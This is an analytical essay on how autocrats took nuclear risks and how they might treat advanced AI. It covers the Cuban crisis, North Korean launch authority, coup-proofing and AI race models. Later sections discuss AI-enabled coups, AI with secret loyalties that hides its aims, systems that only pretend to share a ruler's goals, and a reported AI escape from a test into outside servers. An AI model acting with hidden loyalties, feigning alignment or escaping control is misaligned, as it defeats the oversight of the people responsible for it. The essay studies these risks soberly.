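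Khrushchev summoned the Presidium on the night of October 22, before President Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles on television. According to notes of the meeting, he said that he had only wanted to frighten the Americans and that the crisis could now end in a big war. The members also had to decide what General Issa Pliyev, who commanded more than 40,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, could do if the Americans landed. Pliyev had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons as well as the missiles, and a Soviet general later claimed that Khrushchev had told Pliyev that summer he could use the short-range weapons if he lost contact with Moscow. That night Moscow ordered Pliyev to fight without nuclear weapons. *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962* (Fursenko, 2006) gives Mikoyan a critical role in the meeting and credits his political maneuvering in a body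 that avoided open disagreement.

Three days later Khrushchev began to retreat. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, he took Kennedy's insistence on a blockade as a sign that the United States was preparing for war, and he had decided to remove at least some of the missiles by the time he met the Presidium on October 25. On October 28 he announced that he would withdraw them, in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Castro had urged him to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev told Novotný on October 30 that the suggestion had appalled him because millions would die in the Soviet Union too.

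Khrushchev hadn't consulted Castro about the retreat. He sent Mikoyan to Havana for talks, which began on November 3 and are described in Zubok's *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union*. Castro hoped to keep the short-range nuclear weapons, which the Americans hadn't demanded that the Soviets remove. Mikoyan refused, and Soviet ships took them home.

### What his colleagues punished

The Presidium removed Khrushchev in October 1964. His colleagues accused him of ignoring and insulting them, reorganizing the party without good reason and mismanaging agriculture. Dmitry Polyansky, a Presidium member, had helped prepare a harsher report, which also accused Khrushchev of bringing the world to the edge of nuclear war over Cuba and then accepting the Americans' terms. The Central Committee instead heard a speech by Mikhail Suslov that dealt mainly with Khrushchev's leadership style and domestic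 failures. When colleagues raised Cuba at the Presidium meeting, Khrushchev reportedly answered that they had all decided on it together.

The insiders who could have punished Khrushchev for putting missiles in Cuba had approved the decision, which made it an awkward charge to bring against him. So they waited two years and then relied mostly on other complaints. He might have stayed in power if the harvest had been better. He was given a pension and a house outside Moscow, where he lived quietly until his death in 1971. A leader weighing the same decision could reasonably have seen that punishment as small and uncertain.

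The draft report criticized both the gamble and the retreat. Some of Khrushchev's colleagues seem to have minded the humiliation as much as the danger, and a successor who learned from his fall might have concluded that backing down was the mistake. Insiders who punish a leader for losing can make him reluctant to back down, as voters can in Downs and Rocke's model.

### Kennedy in the same crisis

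Kennedy could lose office at an election, and his party faced one on November 6, 1962. The people who could punish him mostly wanted him to take more risk. Many of his advisers at first favored bombing the missile sites. On October 22, when he told the leaders of Congress about the blockade, Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright argued for an invasion instead. Robert Kennedy later wrote that he and his brother had agreed that Congress would have impeached the president for doing nothing.

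Kennedy chose the blockade, and the American bomber force went to its highest alert short of war. Theodore Sorensen, his speechwriter, recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. On October 27 a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over Cuba, killing the pilot, and Kennedy decided not to retaliate. That evening he offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, and told only a handful of advisers. Hiding this concession from voters, Congress and even his vice president helped him reach the safer outcome.

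Kennedy's earlier choices had also helped cause the crisis. He had let Cuban exiles attempt an invasion in 1961 and had since approved a campaign of sabotage, which gave Castro a reason to want protection. These choices don't suggest that elected leaders are cautious.

The American system made better use of disagreement. Kennedy leaned toward an air strike on the first day, but his advisers argued about it openly for most of a week, often while he was out of the room, and he changed his mind before acting. Mikoyan raised equally good objections in the spring, when Khrushchev could have dropped the plan without losing anything, but Khrushchev went ahead anyway. Two leaders in one crisis are too few to show how much of the difference came from their institutions. Another president might have taken the generals' advice, and Mikoyan's objections might have persuaded another Soviet leader.

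### The Kims build through famine and sanctions

Kim Il Sung began North Korea's nuclear program and made its clearest retreat. In June 1994, while the Clinton administration was considering an attack on the reactor at Yongbyon, he offered former president Jimmy Carter a freeze. He died a few weeks later, and his son Kim Jong Il concluded the agreement that October. It stopped plutonium production for eight years. In that time a famine killed at least several hundred thousand people, and Kim Jong Il secretly began enriching uranium as a second route to the bomb. He tested a weapon in 2006. The preamble of *DPRK Constitution 2019* (2019) praises him for making the country "a nuclear state" while the socialist world was collapsing.

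Kim Jong Un has built far more weapons than his father did. In a September 2022 speech, he dared foreign governments to keep up their sanctions and said there could be no bargaining over the weapons (DW, *N. Korea threatens nuclear strikes if 'provoked'*, 2022). Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, estimates that the country had about 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026 and could make enough material for another 7 to 18 a year.

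North Korea's archives are closed, so nobody outside the country knows whether any official argued against these choices, but its formal institutions offer no place to object. According to the analyst Myeongguk Cheon, a 2013 law gave Kim alone the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 the assembly unanimously passed the law that replaced it, according to IFANS's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*.

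Constitutional changes published in 2026 removed even the formal checks on Kim's power. 38 North's *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (2026) notes that the new text places Kim's state office, chairman of the State Affairs Commission, ahead of the assembly. Kim can now veto the assembly's laws and dismiss its members. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) adds that the assembly can no longer remove him. It would never have tried, so the change matters mainly as a sign of how Kim wants officials to see him.

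All three Kims kept power until they died or have it still. Their people have paid for the arsenal in poverty and isolation.

### Who can launch if the ruler is dead

If only one man can order a nuclear launch, an enemy who kills him may disarm the country. Kim can reduce this danger by letting somebody else order a launch, but he then has to trust that person with the country's most powerful weapons, in peacetime as well as in war.

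Smith and Bernstein (2022), in *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control*, interviewed more than twenty specialists and compared five ways of handling the problem.

| Arrangement | If an enemy kills Kim | What it costs him |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Units carry out an order that he prepared in advance | He remains the obvious target, and nobody can adapt the plan |
| Named successor | The successor decides | He creates a rival, who might prefer to hold fire and survive |
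| Delegation after his order | Officers choose how to carry out the order, if he gave one in time | He may wait too long, or give up control of a crisis he could have survived |
| Delegation in advance | Officers may launch under conditions that he set | Officers may misread events, and others learn that he isn't the only man fit to decide |
| Mixed | Officers control short-range weapons, while long-range ones depend on his orders | The risk of a mistake is limited to a few units |

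If Kim Jong Un named a successor to take over nuclear command, he would face the crown prince problem, the risk that an heir tries to seize power early. The successor would need a separate command post and a good knowledge of the arsenal, so Kim couldn't keep the choice secret for long. His generals are no easier to trust, and he has replaced them much more often than his father or grandfather did.

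In an article for War on the Rocks, Vipin Narang and Ankit Panda compare these choices across countries. A fairly secure state can accept a system that fails safe, in which weapons stay unused if something goes wrong, while a state that expects a stronger enemy to attack is tempted by one that fails deadly. They put China in the first group and think North Korea probably belongs in the second.

Kim has to balance deterrence against the risk of a mistaken launch, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an enemy government values his death at 50 and counts nuclear retaliation as a loss of 500. It attacks only if it puts the chance of retaliation below 10 percent, so Kim can deter it with one trusted command that it thinks is at least 10 percent likely to retaliate after his death. Giving more people launch authority adds deterrence he doesn't need and makes a mistaken launch more likely. If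 each command has a 1 percent chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the total risk is 1 percent with one command and about 39 percent with fifty independent crews.

The 2022 law seems to favor the automatic arrangement. If an attack endangers the command system, a strike follows "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* identifies this clause as new. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) found nothing in the law passing authority to a successor, though the law creates a command organization of Kim's appointees to assist him throughout.

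Article 89 of the 2026 constitution goes further by giving Kim command of the nuclear forces and saying that he "may" delegate the authority to use them to that organization. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls this the first time that North Korea has mentioned delegation. 38 North disagrees. It reads the 2022 law as already allowing delegation and thinks that Article 89 only makes public what had been in North Korea's war plans for years. The explicit permission is new, but nobody outside the country can tell whether the officers' orders changed.

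Some news reports overstated what North Korea had changed. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026) carried a report that the country had just amended its constitution to order an automatic launch if an enemy killed Kim. The clause it described is in the nuclear law, where it has appeared in nearly the same words since 2022. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* confirms that the full constitution, which North Korea released in November 2026, contains the command and delegation clauses.

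North Korea's assembly amended the constitution in March 2026, after American forces seized Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela in January and an Israeli strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28. In *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, Bulin treats the change as a likely response to these events. But the published text combines several years of revisions, and Kim already feared such an attack in 2022. The two events may have persuaded him to make an existing arrangement public, because it could not deter an attack while it was secret.

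New weapons push Kim to delegate more widely. In February 2026 North Korea presented 50 launchers for short-range nuclear rockets. Robert Kelly, a Korea specialist at Pusan National University, argues that these could become useless in a war if Pyongyang lost contact with the front, unless Kim let front-line commanders decide for themselves whether to fire.

Elected leaders have delegated too. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach the president, and Kennedy left it in place. Both accepted a chance of a mistaken launch, but neither had to worry that the officers would use that authority to overthrow him. A personalist ruler who distrusts his generals is less willing to delegate, which may make an accident less likely in peacetime. But it makes a launch more likely in a crisis, because if Kim thinks his weapons will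 be useless once he is dead, he has a reason to fire them while he is alive.

### Why they backed down

Mao agreed to talks, Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba and Kim Il Sung offered to freeze his nuclear program, each after an enemy had made the danger to him hard to ignore. None of them acted as if he expected to survive a nuclear war, despite what Mao had told the delegates in Moscow. They had been much bolder when the likely victims were border guards or hungry peasants. This fits the earlier distinction between disasters that mainly harm other people and disasters that would also harm the ruler.

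The rulers' retreats support that distinction less than they seem to. A nuclear war would have destroyed their countries and their life's work as well, so the retreats can't show which loss the rulers feared. Kennedy made concessions too, even though he answered to voters. The evidence is also subject to survivorship bias, because if a ruler had failed to back down in time, the war might have destroyed the archives and left few historians.

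Luck also helped prevent war. By October 27, 1962, both leaders wanted to avoid one and Khrushchev had begun to look for a way out, but war nearly started anyway. That day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the American plane without asking Moscow, and American ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some of the crew's accounts, the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo for firing and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

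These rulers could retreat because they learned of the danger in time and still controlled most of what they had started. Khrushchev had six days between Kennedy's speech and his own announcement, and his missiles stayed on their launchers while he decided. A ruler who has deployed a dangerous AI system may get no ultimatum, and if he has already lost control of the system, he will not be able to retreat even if he is willing to.

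## Advanced AI as a ruler's protection and as his rival

Foreign enemies frightened Mao, Khrushchev and Kim Il Sung into backing down, but a dictator who loses power by force usually loses it to his own subordinates. Advanced AI could protect him from them by doing their work, but it could also become a more dangerous subordinate than any of them. His willingness to gamble on AI depends partly on which outcome he expects.

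### How dictators fall

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders, such as officers, ministers or party colleagues, removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings drove out 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign states removed 16. The count leaves out rulers who died naturally or left office constitutionally, so it is compatible with the earlier estimate that coups cause about a third of all exits.

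Rulers respond with coup-proofing. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes how this worked in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Rulers there gave key commands to relatives and members of their own tribe or sect, built a second army alongside the regular one, and had several security services watch the soldiers and one another. The second army can be weaker than the regular one, as long as it is near the capital and strong enough to stop the few units that a plot can recruit. Many rulers also divide command among rival generals and rotate officers before they can build a following.

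Any force that guards a ruler can also plot against him. Hafez al-Assad of Syria let his brother Rifaat command a private army that protected the regime. In 1984, after Hafez had fallen ill, Rifaat sent its tanks into Damascus to claim power. Hafez made him back down and later exiled him. Omar al-Bashir of Sudan built up the Rapid Support Forces as a counterweight to his army, and in April 2019 their commander helped the army overthrow him.

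Caitlin Talmadge explains in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that a ruler who fears a coup limits communication between his officers, as Saddam Hussein did. Such a ruler also promotes loyal officers over able ones, restricts training and keeps decisions to himself, all of which makes his army worse at fighting. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986 and losing the war looked more dangerous, Saddam accepted more risk of a coup by letting some units train properly and giving their commanders more freedom. Those units retook Faw in under two days in April 1988.

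### Guards who cannot refuse

AI might free a ruler from this trade-off by giving him competent forces that don't plot against him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues at the research organization Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy running. AI systems and robots that outperformed human experts could take over these jobs, and their makers could design them to obey one person.

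An example with invented numbers shows how this would help the ruler. Suppose he needs 60 of his 100 army units to obey him in a crisis, so plotters can stop him by winning over 41. If machines that always obey replace 40 of the units, the plotters must win over 41 of the remaining 60, which is 68 percent of the human units instead of 41 percent. If machines replace 60 units, the plotters cannot stop him even if every human unit defects.

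Soldiers' refusals have sometimes decided who ruled. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power, but members of the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army went in. Deng Xiaoping could not have known beforehand how many generals would follow Xu's example, an uncertainty that a ruler with machine soldiers would not face.

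The argument also applies to ordinary citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) claims that states have served people's interests partly because they needed people's labor. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. The Oxford economist Carvalho adds in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that a country's military power would no longer depend on the size of its population. Elites would then have less reason to pay for schools or to support people who had lost their jobs. He presents this as an unlikely extreme, not a forecast.

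In selectorate theory's terms, the ruler's winning coalition would shrink, and with it the number of people whose safety he has to consider. He also gains by getting such a system before a plot succeeds. That raises *G*, the gain from racing, more for a ruler who fears a coup than for a president who expects to retire safely. Elected leaders could still be tempted. Forethought imagines a popular president who fills the executive branch with AI systems that put his directives first. It also imagines a head of state who insists during a foreign crisis that military robots obey him, without anyone settling what they should do if his orders are illegal.

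But generals can foresee that once the machines work, the ruler will no longer need them, so they have little reason to believe his promises to keep paying them. Their best chance to stage a coup is before the machines are ready. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) found this pattern among rulers who balanced the army with other armed forces. Coups against them were less likely to succeed, but creating a new force made an attempt more likely in the following year. A ruler might therefore begin by using AI for surveillance and office work, which threatens fewer armed men. He might instead hide the military program, but that would also hide it from anyone who might check its safety.

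The AI systems in this argument are also far more capable than those that existed when Forethought published its report in 2025, as the report acknowledges. Until machines can repair and supply one another, technicians, power engineers and chip suppliers can still refuse to work. Their refusal might take effect more slowly than a tank commander's, but a ruler who had dismissed half his army would be vulnerable to it.

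### A subordinate he cannot frighten

A ruler controls his human subordinates by paying them, threatening them and guessing what they want. Bribes and threats don't work on an AI system, which made it attractive as an adviser but also means that the ruler himself can't use them to control it.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators are especially exposed to algorithms. His precedent is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and left Sejanus, the commander of his guard, in control of what he heard and whom he saw. Harari then imagines a future dictator whose security algorithm warns him that his defense minister is about to kill him. The dictator may die if he ignores the warning, but if he has the minister shot, he is letting the algorithm choose who survives at court. An AI system would have to win over legislators, judges and a great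 many voters to gain the same influence in a democracy, whereas under a dictator it has to manipulate only one suspicious man.

Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, disagrees with that ranking in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025). Veitch thinks authoritarian states and democracies are equally vulnerable, because both depend on punishing people who break rules and an autonomous AI system does not respond to punishment. Both Harari and Veitch are reasoning from imagined cases, so nobody can yet say who is right. Harari's point about the number of people to manipulate seems sound for a system that gives advice. For one that controls power grids or weapons, the number of decision-makers matters less, and Veitch's view is more plausible.

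The people who build the system may be a more immediate danger to the ruler than the system itself. Forethought warns of secret loyalties, in which an AI system appears to serve its official owner but serves somebody else. The head of an AI project could have such a loyalty built in and passed on as each generation of AI helps to build the next. Researchers have made experimental models that hide their true aims until they can act on them, and government inspectors might miss such an aim if they understood the system much less well than its builders. Carvalho thinks that large AI companies could also pressure a whole country openly by cutting off its access, which he compares to a national strike.

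AI protects the ruler from many small betrayals but exposes him to a single very large one. In the example above, the 40 machine units probably run on the same system. If a builder turns that system against the ruler, he loses all 40 at once and then needs every one of his 60 human units. Human plotters have to recruit officers one at a time, and any of them may report the plot, while one engineer with the right access might not need to recruit anyone.

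A ruler could try to coup-proof his AI as the rulers Quinlivan studied coup-proofed their armies. He could put a relative in charge of the laboratory, buy systems from rival makers and have them monitor one another, and rotate engineers so that none of them learns the whole design. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers, which would protect the public from a ruler and also protect him from his suppliers. But a relative may know nothing about AI, and engineers who can't talk to one another will miss faults, much as Saddam's army lost battles because its officers were divided. Rival systems may also share weaknesses if their makers trained them similarly.

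A ruler who replaces his soldiers and officials with AI also removes the people most able to switch it off if it turns against him. Forethought points out that a leader might seize power with AI systems that only pretend to share his aims, and then lose power to them.

### Stopping AI or taking charge of its builders

Some rulers have held back a technology because they feared its political effects. Egor Kankrin, finance minister to Tsar Nicholas I, opposed railways, and Russia built few until its defeat in the Crimean War showed how far it had fallen behind. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites block new technology when they expect to lose power because of it. In their model, firmly entrenched rulers rarely block innovation, because it can't easily dislodge them. Rulers are most likely to block it when they are secure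 enough to resist change but could lose power if it came.

Modern dictators have more often kept the technology and controlled who uses it. China's leaders let in the internet and built a system of filters and censors around it. North Korea's leaders keep nearly all their subjects offline but train hackers who steal money and secrets abroad.

The table uses invented numbers to show why a ruler who fears AI might still want it. Each figure is his chance of losing power in a given way over ten years.

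| How he loses power | He halts AI | Companies control it | He takes over its builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers or colleagues remove him | 10% | 6% | 3% |
| The builders turn AI against him | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| The AI system escapes everyone's control | 0% | 2% | 4% |
| Total | 10% | 15% | 9% |

He takes over the builders because that gives him the lowest total risk. But loss of control, the only listed risk that endangers everybody else, is then twice as likely as it would be under the companies, assuming his loyal managers are less competent and hear less bad news. Taking over the builders can therefore make AI safer for a ruler while making it more dangerous for the rest of the world.

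The result changes if the ruler considers loss of control much worse than a coup, which he might survive. If he counts loss of control as twice as bad, taking over the builders scores 13 and halting scores 10. He halts, since a lower score is better.

### China's warnings and China's policy

The Chinese Communist Party was tightening its control over technology companies before chatbots became popular. In November 2020 regulators stopped Ant Group's huge share sale days after the company's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Private firms with at least three Party members are supposed to have a Party cell. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

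These measures would help the Party remove an AI executive it distrusted, but they aren't good evidence that it fears AI as a rival, because officials also wanted to prevent monopolies and protect secrets. Officials have censored chatbots so that their answers follow the Party's positions, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), but they censored newspapers in the same way.

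Chinese regulators have explicitly described AI as a possible rival. NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* traces this language to a September 2024 safety framework, in which they did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. In the 2026 edition, Mint reports, the regulators noted that AI was becoming better at deception.

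Writers in the Party's own publications disagreed about this in 2026. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, a June essay for a magazine linked to the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, Yang (2026) called AI a tool of production with no will of its own and warned that treating it as a kind of being could lead to strategic mistakes. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Zhong (2026) then wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary published on *Qiushi*'s website, that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. Zhong blamed weak American attention to safety and insisted that the answer was better governance, not refusing to develop AI.

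The strongest warning came in mid-November, when an article in *Qiushi* described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by jacquesthibs, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. jacquesthibs adds that the article did not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

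Xi Jinping raised the subject with Donald Trump a few days later, when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control," in the English wording of Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He had used almost the same words in a July speech in Shanghai, where he also asked how people could get along with thinking machines, according to People's Daily's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump told the summit that AI called for caution, but that he would not allow any "globalist" regulation of it.

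Xi's phrase doesn't specify which humans should have control. A ruler who feared extinction would use it, and so would one who mainly wanted to keep AI from company founders or foreign governments. In a September article, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed threats to Communist Party rule among the dangers of AI, and Mint reports that he was especially worried about foreign adversaries exploiting it. The rival he described was a hostile state with capable AI, which gives China a reason to build more AI of its own.

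Official policy has followed that reasoning. In May, another *Qiushi* article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu 2026), repeated Xi's view that speeding up AI development is a strategic question for China. When Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws in software, Chinese officials were alarmed and pushed domestic companies to match it. Z.AI said in August that it had done so. One of its founders, Tang Jie, had told employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself and billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions. Self-improvement is the most likely route to the explosion that *Qiushi* warned about four months later. No public report shows that the Party has stopped Z.AI's project.

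Some Chinese experts would accept limits on AI. Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that restrictions should apply only to systems that could exceed their design or change their own goals (sia.ru, *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*). That exception covers the kind of AI that could become a ruler's rival, but it depends on someone recognizing such a system in time. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, goes further. In an interview published in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he argued for putting safety first. In the Chinese version in People's Daily (2026), he said it would be better to slow down slightly than to lead humanity into irreversible danger. People's Daily is the Party's main newspaper, so the subject is not taboo, but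 China Daily added that it did not necessarily share his view.

Given these statements, Chinese leaders have probably heard the argument that AI could escape control and taken it seriously enough to plan for it. The statements don't show what Xi privately believes, and the Party press has other reasons to publish warnings, such as blaming American companies or making China look responsible abroad. So far, the fear of AI as a rival, however sincere, has led to closer supervision of AI but not to a halt in its development.

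### Russia and North Korea

The evidence from Russia is much thinner. Vladimir Putin told students in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Later that month, on a visit to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, he asked its head when AI would "eat us," apparently as a joke. More recently, his public concern has been dependence on foreigners. At a Moscow conference in November 2025, he said Russia needed its own language models to protect its sovereignty. By then Yandex's Dutch parent company had sold the Russian business to Russian investors. Radio 1's *Ученый объяснил, почему человечество не потеряет контроль над ИИ* quotes an academic who dismissed fears of losing control because AI can't set its own goals, but he was not speaking for the government.

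Putin has already faced a protector who turned on him. The Wagner Group, a private army that his government financed, fought for him in Ukraine and then marched toward Moscow in June 2023. It stopped after a deal, and its leader died in a plane crash two months later. A ruler with that experience has good reason to worry about who else can command his weapons, including those that run on AI.

Kim Jong Un has shown interest in AI mainly as a weapon. State media reported in September 2025 that he had watched a test of attack drones and called developing AI for them a top priority. Such drones need little computing power, and he could keep them away from his capital, as rulers who fear coups do with soldiers they don't trust. If he copied or stole a more advanced system, he would be relying on software designed by foreigners, and he would have few specialists who could tell whether it had been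 secretly designed to serve someone else.

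## Whether international competition overrides regime type

Officials in Washington and Beijing cite each other's progress as a reason not to slow down on AI. If holding back only lets a rival build the technology first, it may matter little whether a ruler answers to a politburo, to voters or to nobody. Economists and political scientists have modeled such races, and their models help show when a ruler's own position would still matter.

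### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works with probability *s*, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

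A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams have chosen the same *s* and that neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it already had an even chance of winning, and its AI is now more dangerous if it does, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

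*s* = µ / (2*e*),

and both teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, both choose *s* = 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Both teams would be better off if both had chosen full safety, but each would then gain by cutting its own.

The table gives the chance of disaster in several versions of the race, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. Enmity and µ are both 1 unless the table lists another value.

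| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. A higher µ has the same effect, because skill then matters more to winning and a team gains less by cutting corners on safety. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous.

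The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leading team does the same when it sees a rival close behind. A team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but on average this doesn't offset the added risk in close races. Governments can do little to limit this knowledge, since they spy on one another and companies publish their test scores.

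### Where the ruler enters the model

The teams in the model have no governments, but its enmity parameter, *e*, can represent a ruler's personal stakes. If losing the race would leave him worse off by *g* and a disaster would leave him worse off by *L*, both compared with winning, his enmity is *g*/*L*. It rises if a rival's victory would hurt him more, or if more of the harm from a disaster falls on other people instead of him.

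Suppose, with invented numbers, that µ = 1 and no ruler knows his country's capability. If two checked rulers each count losing as a harm of 40 and a disaster as a harm of 100, *e* is 0.4 and both choose full safety. If two personalist rulers also count losing as 40 but feel only half the harm of a disaster, they count it as 50, so *e* is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 37.5 percent.

If a checked ruler races a personalist one, the chance of disaster is about 10 percent. This case extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues, which gives every team the same enmity. The checked ruler lowers his own safety slightly, from 1 to 0.96, because a careless rival's victory is worth less to him than a careful one's. The personalist ruler therefore makes the race more dangerous both through his own choices, which account for most of the danger, and by leading his rival to take slightly more risk.

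The type of ruler matters much less when µ is very low or very high. At a µ of 0.1, cutting corners almost entirely determines who wins, and the chance of disaster is 88 percent with two checked rulers and 94 percent with two personalists. When µ is 2 or more, skill almost entirely determines who wins, and both types of ruler choose full safety.

Regime type also makes no difference if both rulers think losing the race would be as bad as a disaster, since *e* is then 1 for both. An elected president could believe this if he expected the winner to conquer his country. The difference between the rulers also shrinks if the disaster would kill everyone, but *g* could still differ if only one of them expected a victorious rival to overthrow him.

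### The danger of a close second place

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. A state whose score is ahead by *k* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* = 1 and a 99 percent chance if *m* = 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety buys a larger chance of victory.

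A race in which states can see each other's capabilities is more dangerous than one in which each sees only its own, but only when luck matters so little that a lead is highly decisive. When luck matters more, that danger is outweighed because some states discover they are far apart and compete less. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states become less careful, because each one's caution protects it less.

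One of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, partly because Khrushchev boasted that it was, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 American officials learned that the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows elected leaders speeding up in a race they were already winning, but it fits the model loosely because building missiles isn't the same as neglecting safety.

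*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that choose between deploying a technology now and waiting until they understand it better. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits unless it catches up. A very hostile state that is close behind deploys early, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. On this view, a personalist ruler who believes he would not survive a rival's victory is more dangerous when he is close behind than when he is level or far behind.

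China may be in roughly that position. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that experts put the American lead at a few months in January 2026. The result depends on whether Xi Jinping considers an American victory nearly as bad as a disaster, which is unknown.

Safer technology can also make a race more dangerous. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, neither state deploys the most capable version of a technology if each attempt to use it carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. If engineers reduce that chance to just under 17 percent, both states deploy it, and disaster becomes more likely overall.

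The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the claim about second place. Players chose the unsafe option more readily when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponents' earlier moves. Their appetite for risk alone did not explain their choices. The experiment is evidence that position matters, but weaker evidence of how much it would matter to a ruler, because no player's life or office was at stake.

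### The case for restraint

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a ruler who wants to survive should not race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. Advocates of a US race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing extremely dangerous.

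A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have reason to attack the data centers before the system was finished. It might hold back if it didn't understand the threat, but then it wouldn't be racing. It might also hold back if it didn't know about the project, but a project so large is unlikely to stay secret. Or it might expect to win the race itself, but then it would be close behind, which leaves no time for caution.

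Loss of control becomes more dangerous under the same assumptions. A system that could defeat the strongest armies could also destroy the state that built it. To give a decisive lead, it would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving its builders little time to learn how to control it. Even if they did learn to control it, the few people in command of it could overpower their own government.

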